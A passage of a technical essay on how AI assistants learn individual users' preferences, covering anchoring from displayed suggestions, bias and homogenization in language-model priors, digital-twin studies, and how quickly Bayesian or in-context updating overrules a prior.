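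Randomised display suits cases where the assistant has to show something. In the travel example, highlighting the train and the car equally often cancels the pull toward the highlighted option, so the learner reaches the right conclusion without knowing how strong the pull is. But the assistant then highlights the option it considers worse on half the trips. It could instead randomise only a small share of its displays and use them to measure the pull.

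Suppose the assistant shows a figure and asks what an hour is worth. If $m$ is the displayed figure, $\theta$ the user's true value and $\alpha$ the strength of the pull, the answer is

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha m + \text{noise}$$

The assistant shows 30 francs to one random group of users and 50 to another. If the second group's answers are 8 francs higher on average, $\alpha$ is 8/20, or 0.4. With 100 users in each group and a standard deviation of 20 francs in their answers, this estimate has a standard error of 0.14. It is also an average across users, some of whom will be far more suggestible than others.

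Modelling the pull means putting this estimate into the likelihood. For a user who sees 40 francs and answers 28, the corrected value is (28 − 0.4 × 40)/0.6, or 20 francs. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the noise, so the answer contains only 0.6², or 36%, as much information as one given without a suggestion. In the train example, the correction reduces only the weight of choices that follow the suggestion. A car trip against the assistant's advice still divides the odds by 4, whatever the value of $a$, because the user must have chosen it independently.

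The correction depends on getting the strength of the pull right. A learner that assumes too weak a pull can still favour the wrong type after 20 trips, as the last row of the table shows. One that assumes too strong a pull fails to recognise agreement. If the user were time-minded and took the train on 18 of 20 trips, a learner that assumed $a = 0.8$ would lower the probability of the right type from 0.8 to 0.73.

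A displayed prediction might change what people go on to enjoy, as well as distort what they report. Subtracting the pull from their answers would then recover a taste they no longer have. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users (2024)* describes modelling such changes either with equations from research on how opinions spread or by learning from data how recommendations shift preferences. An assistant could distinguish the two effects by asking the same question again some weeks later without showing a prediction. If the answer returned to what it was before the prediction was first shown, the prediction had affected only the report.

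## Bias and homogenization across people

Even after correcting for how an assistant's suggestions influence the evidence users provide, the prior may suit some users much better than others. A language model's guesses can be wrong in the same direction for a whole group of people, which is *bias*. They can also make different people look more alike than they are, which is *homogenization*.

Let $m_i$ be the centre of the prior for person $i$, $\beta_i$ what that person really wants, and $\bar m_g$ and $\bar\beta_g$ the averages of the two in the person's group. The centre's error is then

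$$m_i - \beta_i = (\bar m_g - \bar\beta_g) + \big[(m_i - \bar m_g) - (\beta_i - \bar\beta_g)\big]$$

The first term is the bias, which every member of the group shares. When GPT-4o valued low-paid drivers' time at nearly half their hourly wage, its error was much the same for all of them, so surveying a few low-paid drivers could have corrected it. The term in brackets is specific to each person and averages to zero within the group, so correcting the group's average cannot remove it.

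Priors with similar centres don't necessarily homogenize, because their widths can make up for it. If $w_i$ is the standard deviation of the prior for person $i$, calibrated priors satisfy

$$\text{Var}(\beta_i) = \text{Var}(m_i) + \text{average of } w_i^2$$

Suppose the amount travellers would pay to save an hour has a standard deviation of 20 francs across people. If each person's prior has a standard deviation of 16 and the prior means have a standard deviation of 12, the priors account for all of that variation, since 144 + 256 = 400. Giving everyone the same prior with a standard deviation of 20 also accounts for it, but doesn't distinguish between people. If the means still vary by 12 but each prior has a standard deviation of only 5, the priors imply a population standard deviation of 13 and give almost no probability to people at the extremes.

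### A typical and an unusual traveller

In a hypothetical population, travellers would pay an average of 40 francs an hour, with a standard deviation of 20. One new user would pay 45 francs and another would pay 80, and only about one traveller in 44 would pay 80 or more. The assistant gives both users the same prior, centred on 40, and then observes each user's value with noise of 20 francs per observation. The table shows the typical error in francs when the prior has the correct standard deviation of 20 and when it is too narrow, at 10.

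| Observations | Typical user, narrow prior | Typical user, correct prior | Unusual user, narrow prior | Unusual user, correct prior | Either user, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | |
| 1 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 32.2 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The typical user is better off with the narrow prior throughout, because it keeps noisy observations from making a good guess worse. For the unusual user, the narrow prior still leaves an error of 18.5 francs after five observations, twice the error with no prior at all. Even the correct prior is slightly worse than none for this user, since a prior that is right about a population improves estimates on average but not for every person. Averaged over all travellers, the typical error after five observations is 8.2 francs with the correct prior, 8.9 with none and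 10.2 with the narrow one.

### The Columbia mega-study

The largest test of whether language models can tell people apart uses *digital twins*, each a language model given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. The information comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the dataset of 2,058 Americans used for the profiles in the persona prior. Its more than 500 questions also cover reasoning and willingness to buy everyday products.

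Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, invited these people back for 19 preregistered studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms, political donations and the sharing of fake news. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's complete earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

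Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| None | 0.734 |
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 |

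Almost all the model's improvement over random answers came from predicting how people generally respond. Adding fourteen demographic facts improved the result by 0.012, and adding several hundred further answers improved it by another 0.002, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The twins do somewhat better when judged by correlation. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the real answers across participants, which shows how well the twins rank people. The correlation averaged 0.197 and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. It was clearly higher when the twins were given participants' full set of answers than when they were given only demographics. A correlation of 0.2 is low, but these data may not allow much better prediction. A conventional machine-learning model was given the same personal information and also trained on other participants'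 answers to the question it was predicting. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29.

The twins' average answers also differed from the human averages, by a mean of 0.352 human standard deviations. A random sample of eight people would estimate the average human answer about as well. More personal information did not improve the twins' averages. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, and lowering the temperature to 0 raised the correlation only to 0.232.

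### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. The first is *insufficient individuation*: the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues describe the language model without personal data as a prior and the twin as a posterior that stays too close to that prior. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) measures this lack of variation with several models and prompt formats, using questions from the original dataset. The median ratio of the twins' standard deviation to the human one ranged from 0.49 to 0.95, depending on the model and format. For film ratings from MovieLens, it was 0.685.

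The second distortion is *stereotyping*. The full twins' answers were closer to the answers of twins given only demographic facts (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people's answers (0.252). In the study of hidden fees, for instance, the answers of liberal participants' twins overstated the participants' support for regulation.

Third, the twins represented some groups worse than others, which Peng and colleagues call *representation bias*. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes, or strong political views, and for those who attended religious services very often or very rarely. Homogenization may explain part of this. If every twin gives cautious answers near the middle of the scale, the twins of moderate people will be accurate even if they reflect nothing specific to those people.

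The fourth is *ideological bias*. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' did, more support for taxes for health care, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less worry about targeted advertising. An assistant with this prior might share a user's data too freely, or assume that the user is happy to let software make decisions.

The last distortion, *hyper-rationality*, means that twins answer more accurately and rationally than the people they simulate. They answered almost perfectly on factual questions that participants got wrong. They also reproduced well-known biases better than new ones. Enrolling people by default made the twins much more willing to donate organs, a textbook result, but didn't affect their choice of a green energy plan. The real participants showed the opposite pattern. A prior for a new product can't rely on a textbook result,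 so the green energy case is closer to what a preference learner would face.

### More favourable results

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found much larger benefits from personal information. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, five economic games with real money and five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions from their interview, their answers to the other survey questions, or both.

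Accuracy here is the share of predictions that exactly match a person's answers. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 59.3%, and adding demographic facts raised this only to 60.4%. The interview alone gave 69.4%, other survey answers gave 69.3%, and the two together gave 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Interviews and survey answers together therefore closed two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, while demographics closed about a twentieth. Most of each interview added little, since accuracy was still 67.1% after Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

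*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a German study, used a household panel that was not designed for building twins. For each of 500 people, it gave three open models up to 766 facts and answers and tested the models on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 0.788, by a measure close to the Columbia one, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the Columbia figure. For Qwen 3, one of the models, accuracy was 0.65 to 0.66 with no personal information, 0.706 with demographics and 0.762 with the full record. The full record helped most on questions where the model's generic answer was often wrong, raising accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 on the easiest third. This is encouraging for unusual users, whose answers a generic guess misses.

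Differences in the kind of question asked probably explain much of the gap between these results and the Columbia ones. Most questions in the German panel are about circumstances such as jobs, housing, migration and household finances, and one such fact often implies another. Only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. The interview study predicted survey opinions from other survey opinions and from a long conversation on related subjects. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews. The Columbia team, by contrast, asked people to react to things they had never discussed.

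Predicting choices with money at stake is closer to preference inference, but the favourable results mostly disappear there. In the economic games, which test how people share money and whether they trust and cooperate, the average prediction error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values don't show how those values respond to incentives.

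For purchases, the best results came from selecting information instead of adding more. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) condensed the Twin-2K-500 answers of 100 people into profiles of their background, how they make decisions and what they value. With two small GPT-5.4 models, the profiles raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the section on what people value, which included their budgets, attitudes to risk and earlier statements of what they would pay. The gain was concentrated in questions about prices.

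In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) went further and kept only seven answers per person, four about restraint in spending and three about the wish for distinctive brands. An automatic search had found these two themes using 20 other people and 20 other products. They then predicted whether 30 new people would buy each of 20 new products at a stated price. Using the seven relevant answers instead of several hundred mixed ones raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in the first survey wave and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the second. The participants gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time, so accuracy was still closer to chance (50%) than to their own consistency.

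### Why the metric changes the verdict

The same digital twins can look impressive or useless depending on the score. Toubia and colleagues reported that their original twins were 71.7% accurate. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) put this at about 87.7% of the participants' own consistency. Dividing by people's consistency is reasonable, since no predictor should have to beat it, but the ratio needs a baseline. If we divide the Columbia results by the same measure of consistency, which comes from other tasks, the full twins score 92%, a model given no information about the person scores 90%, and random answers score 77%.

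Accuracy and correlation can also change independently. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the twins with only demographic facts both answer 3, each is off by one point. If the full twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they correctly show that the second person feels less in control. In the actual data for this question, full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A learner could correct the full twins' answers in the example by subtracting one point from each, but it couldn't recover the difference between the two people from the demographic twins' identical answers.

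Peng and colleagues correlate across people for one question, and they point out that the interview study correlated across questions for one person. The correlation across people is the relevant one for a prior about one person's tastes. The correlation across questions is higher when a model's predictions reflect that nearly everybody agrees more with some statements than with others. This probably explains an odd result for personality traits. Simulations from demographics alone had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores, but their average error of 0.65 points was exactly what predicting the sample average for everyone would give. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both correlations on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and were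 no better than chance on about half the tasks.

Low variation, too, is a fault only for some purposes. Measure everything in human standard deviations, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the twins' answers and $r$ their correlation with people's. If the average is right, the mean squared error is

$$1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

The error is smallest when $s = r$. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions vary only a fifth as much as people do, and their error is 0.96, against 1 for giving everybody the average. Twins that vary 0.8 times as much as people are too uniform to represent a population, but they still vary too much to predict individuals well, with an error of 1.32. Making their answers as varied as people's would raise the error to 1.6.

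The same reasoning weakens one of Peng and colleagues' tests. Part of their evidence for insufficient individuation is that the full twins were closer to the model without personal data than to the real people. An ideal forecaster with a correlation of 0.6 would also fail this test, because its predictions would typically lie 0.6 standard deviations from the average and 0.8 from the real people.

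To turn a twin's answer into a prior, an analyst should shrink it towards the population average until $s = r$ and give the prior a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the population's. Assuming a normal distribution, that factor is 0.98 for a typical Columbia outcome, where the correlation is 0.197. Having over 500 answers from a person would therefore make the prior 2% narrower than one for a complete stranger. With the German study's best correlation of 0.590, it would be 19% narrower. An analyst who centres a narrow prior on the twin's unadjusted answer would be claiming far more knowledge than either study supports.

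Wang, Hunt and colleagues explain why matching a population is even weaker evidence that the twins capture individual differences. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would preserve the averages and the spread but remove all information about individuals. In 12 studies they reconstructed from Twin-2K-500, the twins could reproduce average effects while showing little about who differed from the average. Zhang and Ma found that correcting each question's average with some participants' real answers removed most of the bias in personality scores but hardly changed the correlations across people. Forcing the twins' answers into the human distribution made those correlations worse.

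### People whom no simulated respondent resembles

A set of personas can also match the population on every question and still contain nobody like a particular user. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this by treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. Let $d^{95}_{H\to G}$ be the distance from a real person to the nearest simulated one that 95% of real people don't exceed, and $d^{95}_{H\to H}$ the same distance to the nearest other real person. The *respondent coverage gap* is

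$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}$$

The coverage gap, which is based on the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one, should be about 1 if the simulated people are as good as another sample of real people. The *off-support ratio* instead uses the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. If the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the simulated people cluster around common types and miss others.

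Kumagae and Kaneko simulated groups of 100 people with given demographic traits, such as women in their thirties, and compared them with Americans who had those traits. The table shows some of their results for the World Values Survey.

| Source of simulated people | Respondent coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 0.793 |
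| Real answers, drawn separately for each question | 1.158 | 0.989 |
| Real answers, with correlations between pairs of questions | 1.041 | 0.946 |

All six models in the main test covered real people worse than the method in the fourth row, which builds each simulated person by drawing every answer at random from the real answers to that question. That method has an advantage because it uses answers from the same people it has to cover, but it ignores which opinions go together, so doing worse than it is a poor result. Llama's and Gemma's respondents clustered around typical profiles. GPT-5.4 nano's respondents were about as far from real people as real people are from one another, but they still left many real people uncovered.

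With larger models, more reasoning and a full record of the simulated person's earlier answers, some models matched or slightly beat the random method. None matched the method in the last row. Correcting every question's distribution reduced the six models' gaps to between 1.126 and 1.150, so most of the shortfall comes from how answers combine within a person. A persona prior has no right candidate for a user it doesn't cover, and this kind of misfit probably made its forecasts worse as more answers came in.

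### Politics, class and country

A model given only a few demographic facts about a person has to rely on what it associates with those facts. Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants and 0.57 in simulations based on demographics. The simulated answers varied only 0.70 times as much as the real ones, but they still shifted about one and a half times as far with ideology. The simulations also linked largely unrelated opinions too closely. The average absolute correlation between two survey questions was 0.36, compared with 0.12 among real participants.

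A prior with correlations this strong would make a learner infer too much from each answer. Suppose a user dislikes flying one standard deviation more than average. With a correlation of 0.12, the learner should move its estimate of a related taste by 0.12 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.36, it would move the estimate three times as far, and a user with an unusual combination of views would have to correct the excess one taste at a time.

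Interviews and surveys reduced these distortions by about half. They brought the correlation with ideology down to 0.38 and the link between questions down to 0.21, and raised the variation in answers to 0.87 of the human level. They also reversed two of the Columbia findings. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation, which used no personal facts, 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 64% and 73%. Where the person's answer differed from the demographic prediction, a rich simulation now agreed slightly more often with the person than with the prediction. But answers simulated from a short paragraph that people had written about themselves still leaned heavily towards the stereotype, so a typical user profile with a few lines of self-description may not be enough.

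The simulations showed almost no overall partisan lean. On 92 ideology-related questions, simulations based on demographics were 0.03 standard deviations more liberal than the participants, and those that used interviews and surveys were 0.01 more conservative. The Columbia twins' support for taxes and regulation may therefore be specific to an older model or to particular questions. A prior with no average lean can still be unfair to individuals, since exaggerating liberals' and conservatives' views equally leaves the average unchanged.

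The interview study also measures representation bias. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups, and the same gap in how consistently people answered two weeks later.

| Groups compared by | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
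| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Some groups give less stable answers than others, so no predictor could be equally accurate for all of them. With rich information, the remaining accuracy gaps between groups were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answered. Part of the Columbia pattern may have the same cause, because that analysis compared raw accuracy. But richer data didn't help every group. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews without surveys widened the gap by race by 1.8 points.

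There is much less evidence on culture. The participants in the Columbia and interview studies were all Americans, and those in the German study all lived in Germany. Zhang and Ma compared free-text answers in English and Chinese. Twins with detailed personal information came closer to the general content of people's answers, though differences in language and personal detail remained in both. None of these studies tests one method on comparable people in several countries. An assistant that books journeys in Switzerland using a prior from mostly English text could be biased for all its users, and accuracy figures from American panels would not reveal that bias.

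### Whether a poor starting point matters once people answer

If a prior is weak, a few real choices will outweigh it, and neither bias nor homogenization will last. The example of the two travellers partly supports this. With the correct width, the unusual user's error after five observations was 10.0 francs, not much worse than the 8.9 francs without a prior. But a few choices did not outweigh the narrow prior, and models' stated widths are often too narrow. Homogenization also makes priors too strong, because it leaves out real differences between people.

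Many users give few answers. MovieLens members ignored almost every prompt to predict their own ratings, and an assistant that books two trips a year may never observe 20 comparable choices. If a user stops after one observation, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. At that point, the unusual traveller's error was 22 francs even with the correct prior and 32 with the narrow one, while the typical traveller's was 10 or less.

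A user whom the prior describes badly also has to answer more questions, or put up with more bad bookings, to get the service that a typical user gets immediately. If the Columbia pattern holds for preferences, these users will more often be people with less education and lower incomes. Some will presumably give up before the assistant has learned what they want, so it will collect the fewest corrections from the users whose preferences it predicts worst.

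A weak prior is still better than a strong one in this situation, but widening the prior increases the error for typical users. In the example, the correct prior raised the typical user's error after one observation from 5.7 to 10.3 francs. Since typical users outnumber unusual ones, a designer who tests two priors mainly on people near the average will tend to choose the one that is too narrow. Reporting errors separately for each group, and for the worst-served tenth of users, would show how poorly the narrow prior serves unusual users.

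## How quickly a person's answers overrule the prior

A traveller with unusual preferences gets poor service until their own choices outweigh the assistant's prior. A short calculation shows how many choices that takes if an explicit Bayesian learner does the updating. But if a language model predicts the next choice itself from the earlier ones in its prompt, we can only find the number by experiment, and in some experiments extra choices made no difference.

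### Weighing the prior against the choices

Suppose a language model guesses that a new user likes night trains. The guess gives the coefficient $\beta$ for travelling overnight a normal prior with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$. After $n$ choices, the logarithm of the likelihood is roughly a parabola:

$$\ln p(D\mid\beta) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{nI}{2}(\beta-\hat\beta)^2$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the value that fits the choices best, and $I$ is the *information* in one choice, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of that value. The logarithm of the prior is also a parabola, $-(\beta-m_0)^2/(2\tau^2)$ plus a constant. Adding the two and completing the square gives a normal posterior with precision $1/\tau^2 + nI$ and mean

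$$\frac{\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\,m_0 + nI\,\hat\beta}{\dfrac{1}{\tau^2} + nI}$$

The posterior mean is an average of the prior's centre and the estimate from the choices, each weighted by its precision.

Suppose the model's guess is $m_0 = +1$, but the user dislikes night trains and has a true coefficient of −1. Given a choice between a night train and a day train that is otherwise equal, this user takes the night train with probability 0.27. That choice provides $I = p(1-p)$, or about 0.2, units of information. Revelt and Train's simulated customers also provided about 0.2 units per choice.

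If $\hat\beta$ is close to the truth, the posterior mean reaches zero when the two precisions are equal, so the number of choices needed is

$$n = \frac{1}{I\tau^2}$$

That is 5 choices with a prior standard deviation of 1, and 1,280 with a standard deviation of 1/16. The factor of 16 is realistic because Arcanjo and colleagues needed the same factor for their model's stated ranges. An assistant that books two trips a year would need 640 years to observe 1,280 choices. The table shows the posterior mean for three prior widths.

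| Choices observed | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1/4 | Standard deviation 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 20 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 80 | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,280 | −0.99 | −0.88 | 0.00 |

At zero, the assistant has only stopped favouring night trains. Getting the estimate to −0.5 takes three times as many choices.

### When the formula fails

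The parabolic approximation gives roughly the right counts. With the exact logit likelihood and choices in the expected proportions, the posterior peaks at zero after 4.3 choices instead of 5, and after 1,108 instead of 1,280.

The formula is less reliable for one person's first few choices. There is a 21% chance that this user will take the day train five times out of five. The likelihood then has no peak, because a stronger dislike of night trains always fits the choices better, and $\hat\beta$ diverges to minus infinity. The exact posterior still has a finite peak, at −0.68 for the wider prior, so software should compute it numerically.

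The number of choices needed also depends on the questions. If the day train is so much cheaper that the user would take it 95% of the time, each choice provides only about 0.05 units of information, and 21 choices are needed instead of 5. Real journeys also differ in several ways at once, so one choice is evidence about a combination of tastes.

If the prior gives the true preference zero probability, no number of choices can correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the result stays zero. Suppose the designer assumes that everyone likes night trains at least a little and rules out negative coefficients for them. As a user who dislikes night trains keeps taking day trains, the posterior narrows around values just above zero, all of which are wrong.

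Training can produce the same kind of exclusion. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) trained small neural networks of the kind used in language models on sequences, varying how often the sequences followed a rule. When the rule appeared in training at its true frequency, the network predicted almost exactly as a Bayesian learner with that frequency as its prior would. Without any examples of the rule in training, the network's predictions matched those of a Bayesian learner that gave the rule a prior probability of zero.

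### Updating in a prompt

An engineer can inspect and change $m_0$ and $\tau$ in an explicit learner, but a language model that reads a user's history in its prompt has no such explicit parameters. Its prior comes from its training, and an engineer can infer the strength of that prior only from how the model's predictions change in response to new choices.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model responds to a user's answers on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learned which one the user wanted. The 624 simulated users covered every combination of five attitudes to each feature, except indifference to all four. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on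 100 new sets of flights. They compared it with an explicit Bayesian learner that started by treating all 624 users as equally likely.

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a later summary by two of the researchers (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), reports that the Bayesian learner reached 81% accuracy by the last round. All eight language models did much worse, and most improved little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, ended at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Its accuracy didn't improve with thirty rounds, step-by-step reasoning, or flights shown as plain numbers. People who played the assistant improved significantly between the first round and the last but still fell well short of the Bayesian learner.

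Part of the problem is the model's prior. Gemma did worse for users whose preferences were further from its prior. In one example, it kept assigning high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already contradicted. Van Steenkiste and Linzen describe models defaulting to simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Another part of the problem is that the models fail to act on their beliefs about the user. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then had a program work out the best flight from those ratings. The program's choices were more accurate than the models' own recommendations and matched them less than half the time. Gemma's recommendations hardly improved when the researchers described the Bayesian learner's posterior in words in its prompt.

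*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models read a stranger's film ratings one at a time, inferred which of four viewer types the stranger was, and predicted the stranger's rating for another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type but not reliably better at predicting the rating. In another test, with 100 flips of a biased coin, smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, as if their prior were too strong. Larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 100%, as if each flip counted more than once. Implicit updating can therefore be too slow or too fast, and an analyst can't correct it by adjusting a single number.

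With real users, the untrained models looked much better at first. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people state their preferences and then choose flights in five rounds. Most wanted cheaper flights, so a model could do well by predicting this for everyone. On flights that fitted each participant's stated preferences, the untrained Gemma started ahead of both the trained models and the Bayesian learner, so a cold-start test alone would have favoured it, but its accuracy fell as it was given more of the person's choices.

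### Teaching a model to update

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 simulated conversations. In *oracle teaching*, the simulated assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommended the Bayesian learner's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows estimated final-round accuracy in percent. The training did not include the hotel and shopping tasks.

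| | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.0 | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| Oracle teaching | 61.0 | 53.4 | 61.1 |
| Bayesian teaching | 75.5 | 66.1 | 72.6 |

Models learned more from the Bayesian teacher's guesses than from the right answers. A likely reason is that no one could infer the first round's right answer from the conversation so far, whereas the Bayesian guess follows from it. Random mistakes didn't help in this way, since the trained model barely beat the original when Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with wrong ones. The Bayesian teacher's prior mattered less. Teachers that started from Gemma's prior, or from its opposite, still produced models far better than the original, though the opposite prior reduced accuracy more.

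Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the training had changed inside Gemma. The Bayesian-taught model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian learner 84% of the time, against 69% for the oracle-taught model. When it disagreed, it leaned more towards the learner's second choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read approximate beliefs about the user from both models' internal activity, and the Bayesian-taught model's were closer to the correct posterior. Copying these beliefs into the oracle-taught model closed only part of the gap between the two models. Bayesian teaching had therefore improved both the beliefs and the step from beliefs to a recommendation.

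For the 500 real users, the Bayesian-taught models were more accurate than the Bayesian learner they were trained to imitate. The learner's likelihood was 1 if a set of preferences predicted the user's choice and 0 if it didn't, so a single careless choice permanently ruled out the user's real preferences. Only 40% of participants made choices that matched their stated preferences in at least four of the five rounds. A logit likelihood, which makes an odd choice improbable instead of impossible, would probably have done much better, so the result isn't evidence that explicit updating is worse in general.

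### Feedback that contradicts a model's defaults

A harder test is whether an assistant will follow a user whose feedback contradicts the prior. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that score answers for one person, with that person's earlier comparisons in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those comparisons, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes. After the swap, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97% on one dataset. But they seem to have relied on its topics and wording and made little use of which answer the person preferred.

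The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose makes the update explicit. Each comparison changes a small set of weights $W$ reserved for that user:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, $v$ is a direction linked to high reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the update exactly. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods.

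Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, compared two ways of combining a language model with a bandit that learned each simulated user's habits over 500 requests. Each user had a favourite among six tools for every kind of task, such as ordering coffee, but seldom named it. In one version, the language model received the bandit's probabilities in its prompt and chose the tool. In the other, the bandit chose unless the user asked for a tool by name. With Qwen3-30B, accuracy was 34% when the language model chose and 84% when the bandit did. A language model with no history scored 24%.

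The bandit learned somewhat less when the language model made the choices, but it still ranked the user's favourite first in 83% of cases. Most of the loss therefore came from the language model overriding good information. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is an extreme case because the favourites were arbitrary, so a model's general knowledge could not help predict them. When users spread their choices over several tools, the gap was smaller, at 26% against 46%.

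Other work shows similar behaviour in different settings. The small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) were given examples with every label inverted, but followed the inverted labels only about 52% of the time on two film-review datasets, which is close to chance. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model predicted people's decisions from interviews with them. Its reasoning errors often involved assuming that people would behave in conventionally good ways. For example, when asked how someone would respond to a friend who keeps cancelling, it predicted a talk to repair the friendship, but the person had chosen to withdraw or set a boundary.

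These failures can be avoided. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trained a reward model to adapt to examples in its prompt. As the number of examples grew, the model followed reversed preferences with up to 89% accuracy, even when those preferences favoured more harmful or dishonest answers. A designer who gives feedback this much influence also has to decide which of the model's defaults users should not be able to overrule.

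### Widening the prior

If an explicit learner does the updating, the designer can correct a prior that is too strong. Several methods for doing this come from clinical statistics, where researchers combine a new trial with data from earlier ones and face the same risk that the old data will mislead them. In the night-train example, the uncorrected prior has a standard deviation of 1/16. If the user's first 20 choices alone would give a coefficient of −1, the estimate with this prior is still 0.97.

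The simplest correction multiplies the prior's standard deviation by a factor $c$, which divides its precision by $c^2$. With $c = 16$, the estimate after 20 choices is −0.60. The wider prior makes estimates less accurate for users whose preferences the model predicted correctly. For a user whose coefficient really is +1, the typical error after five choices rises from almost nothing to 0.5, which is still half of what it would be with no prior.

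The choices themselves can also set the width, as in Zou and Liu's method, a version of what clinical statisticians call a *commensurate prior*. For one coefficient, the width that makes the choices most probable is given by

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\!\left(0,\; (\hat\beta-m_0)^2 - \frac{1}{nI}\right)$$

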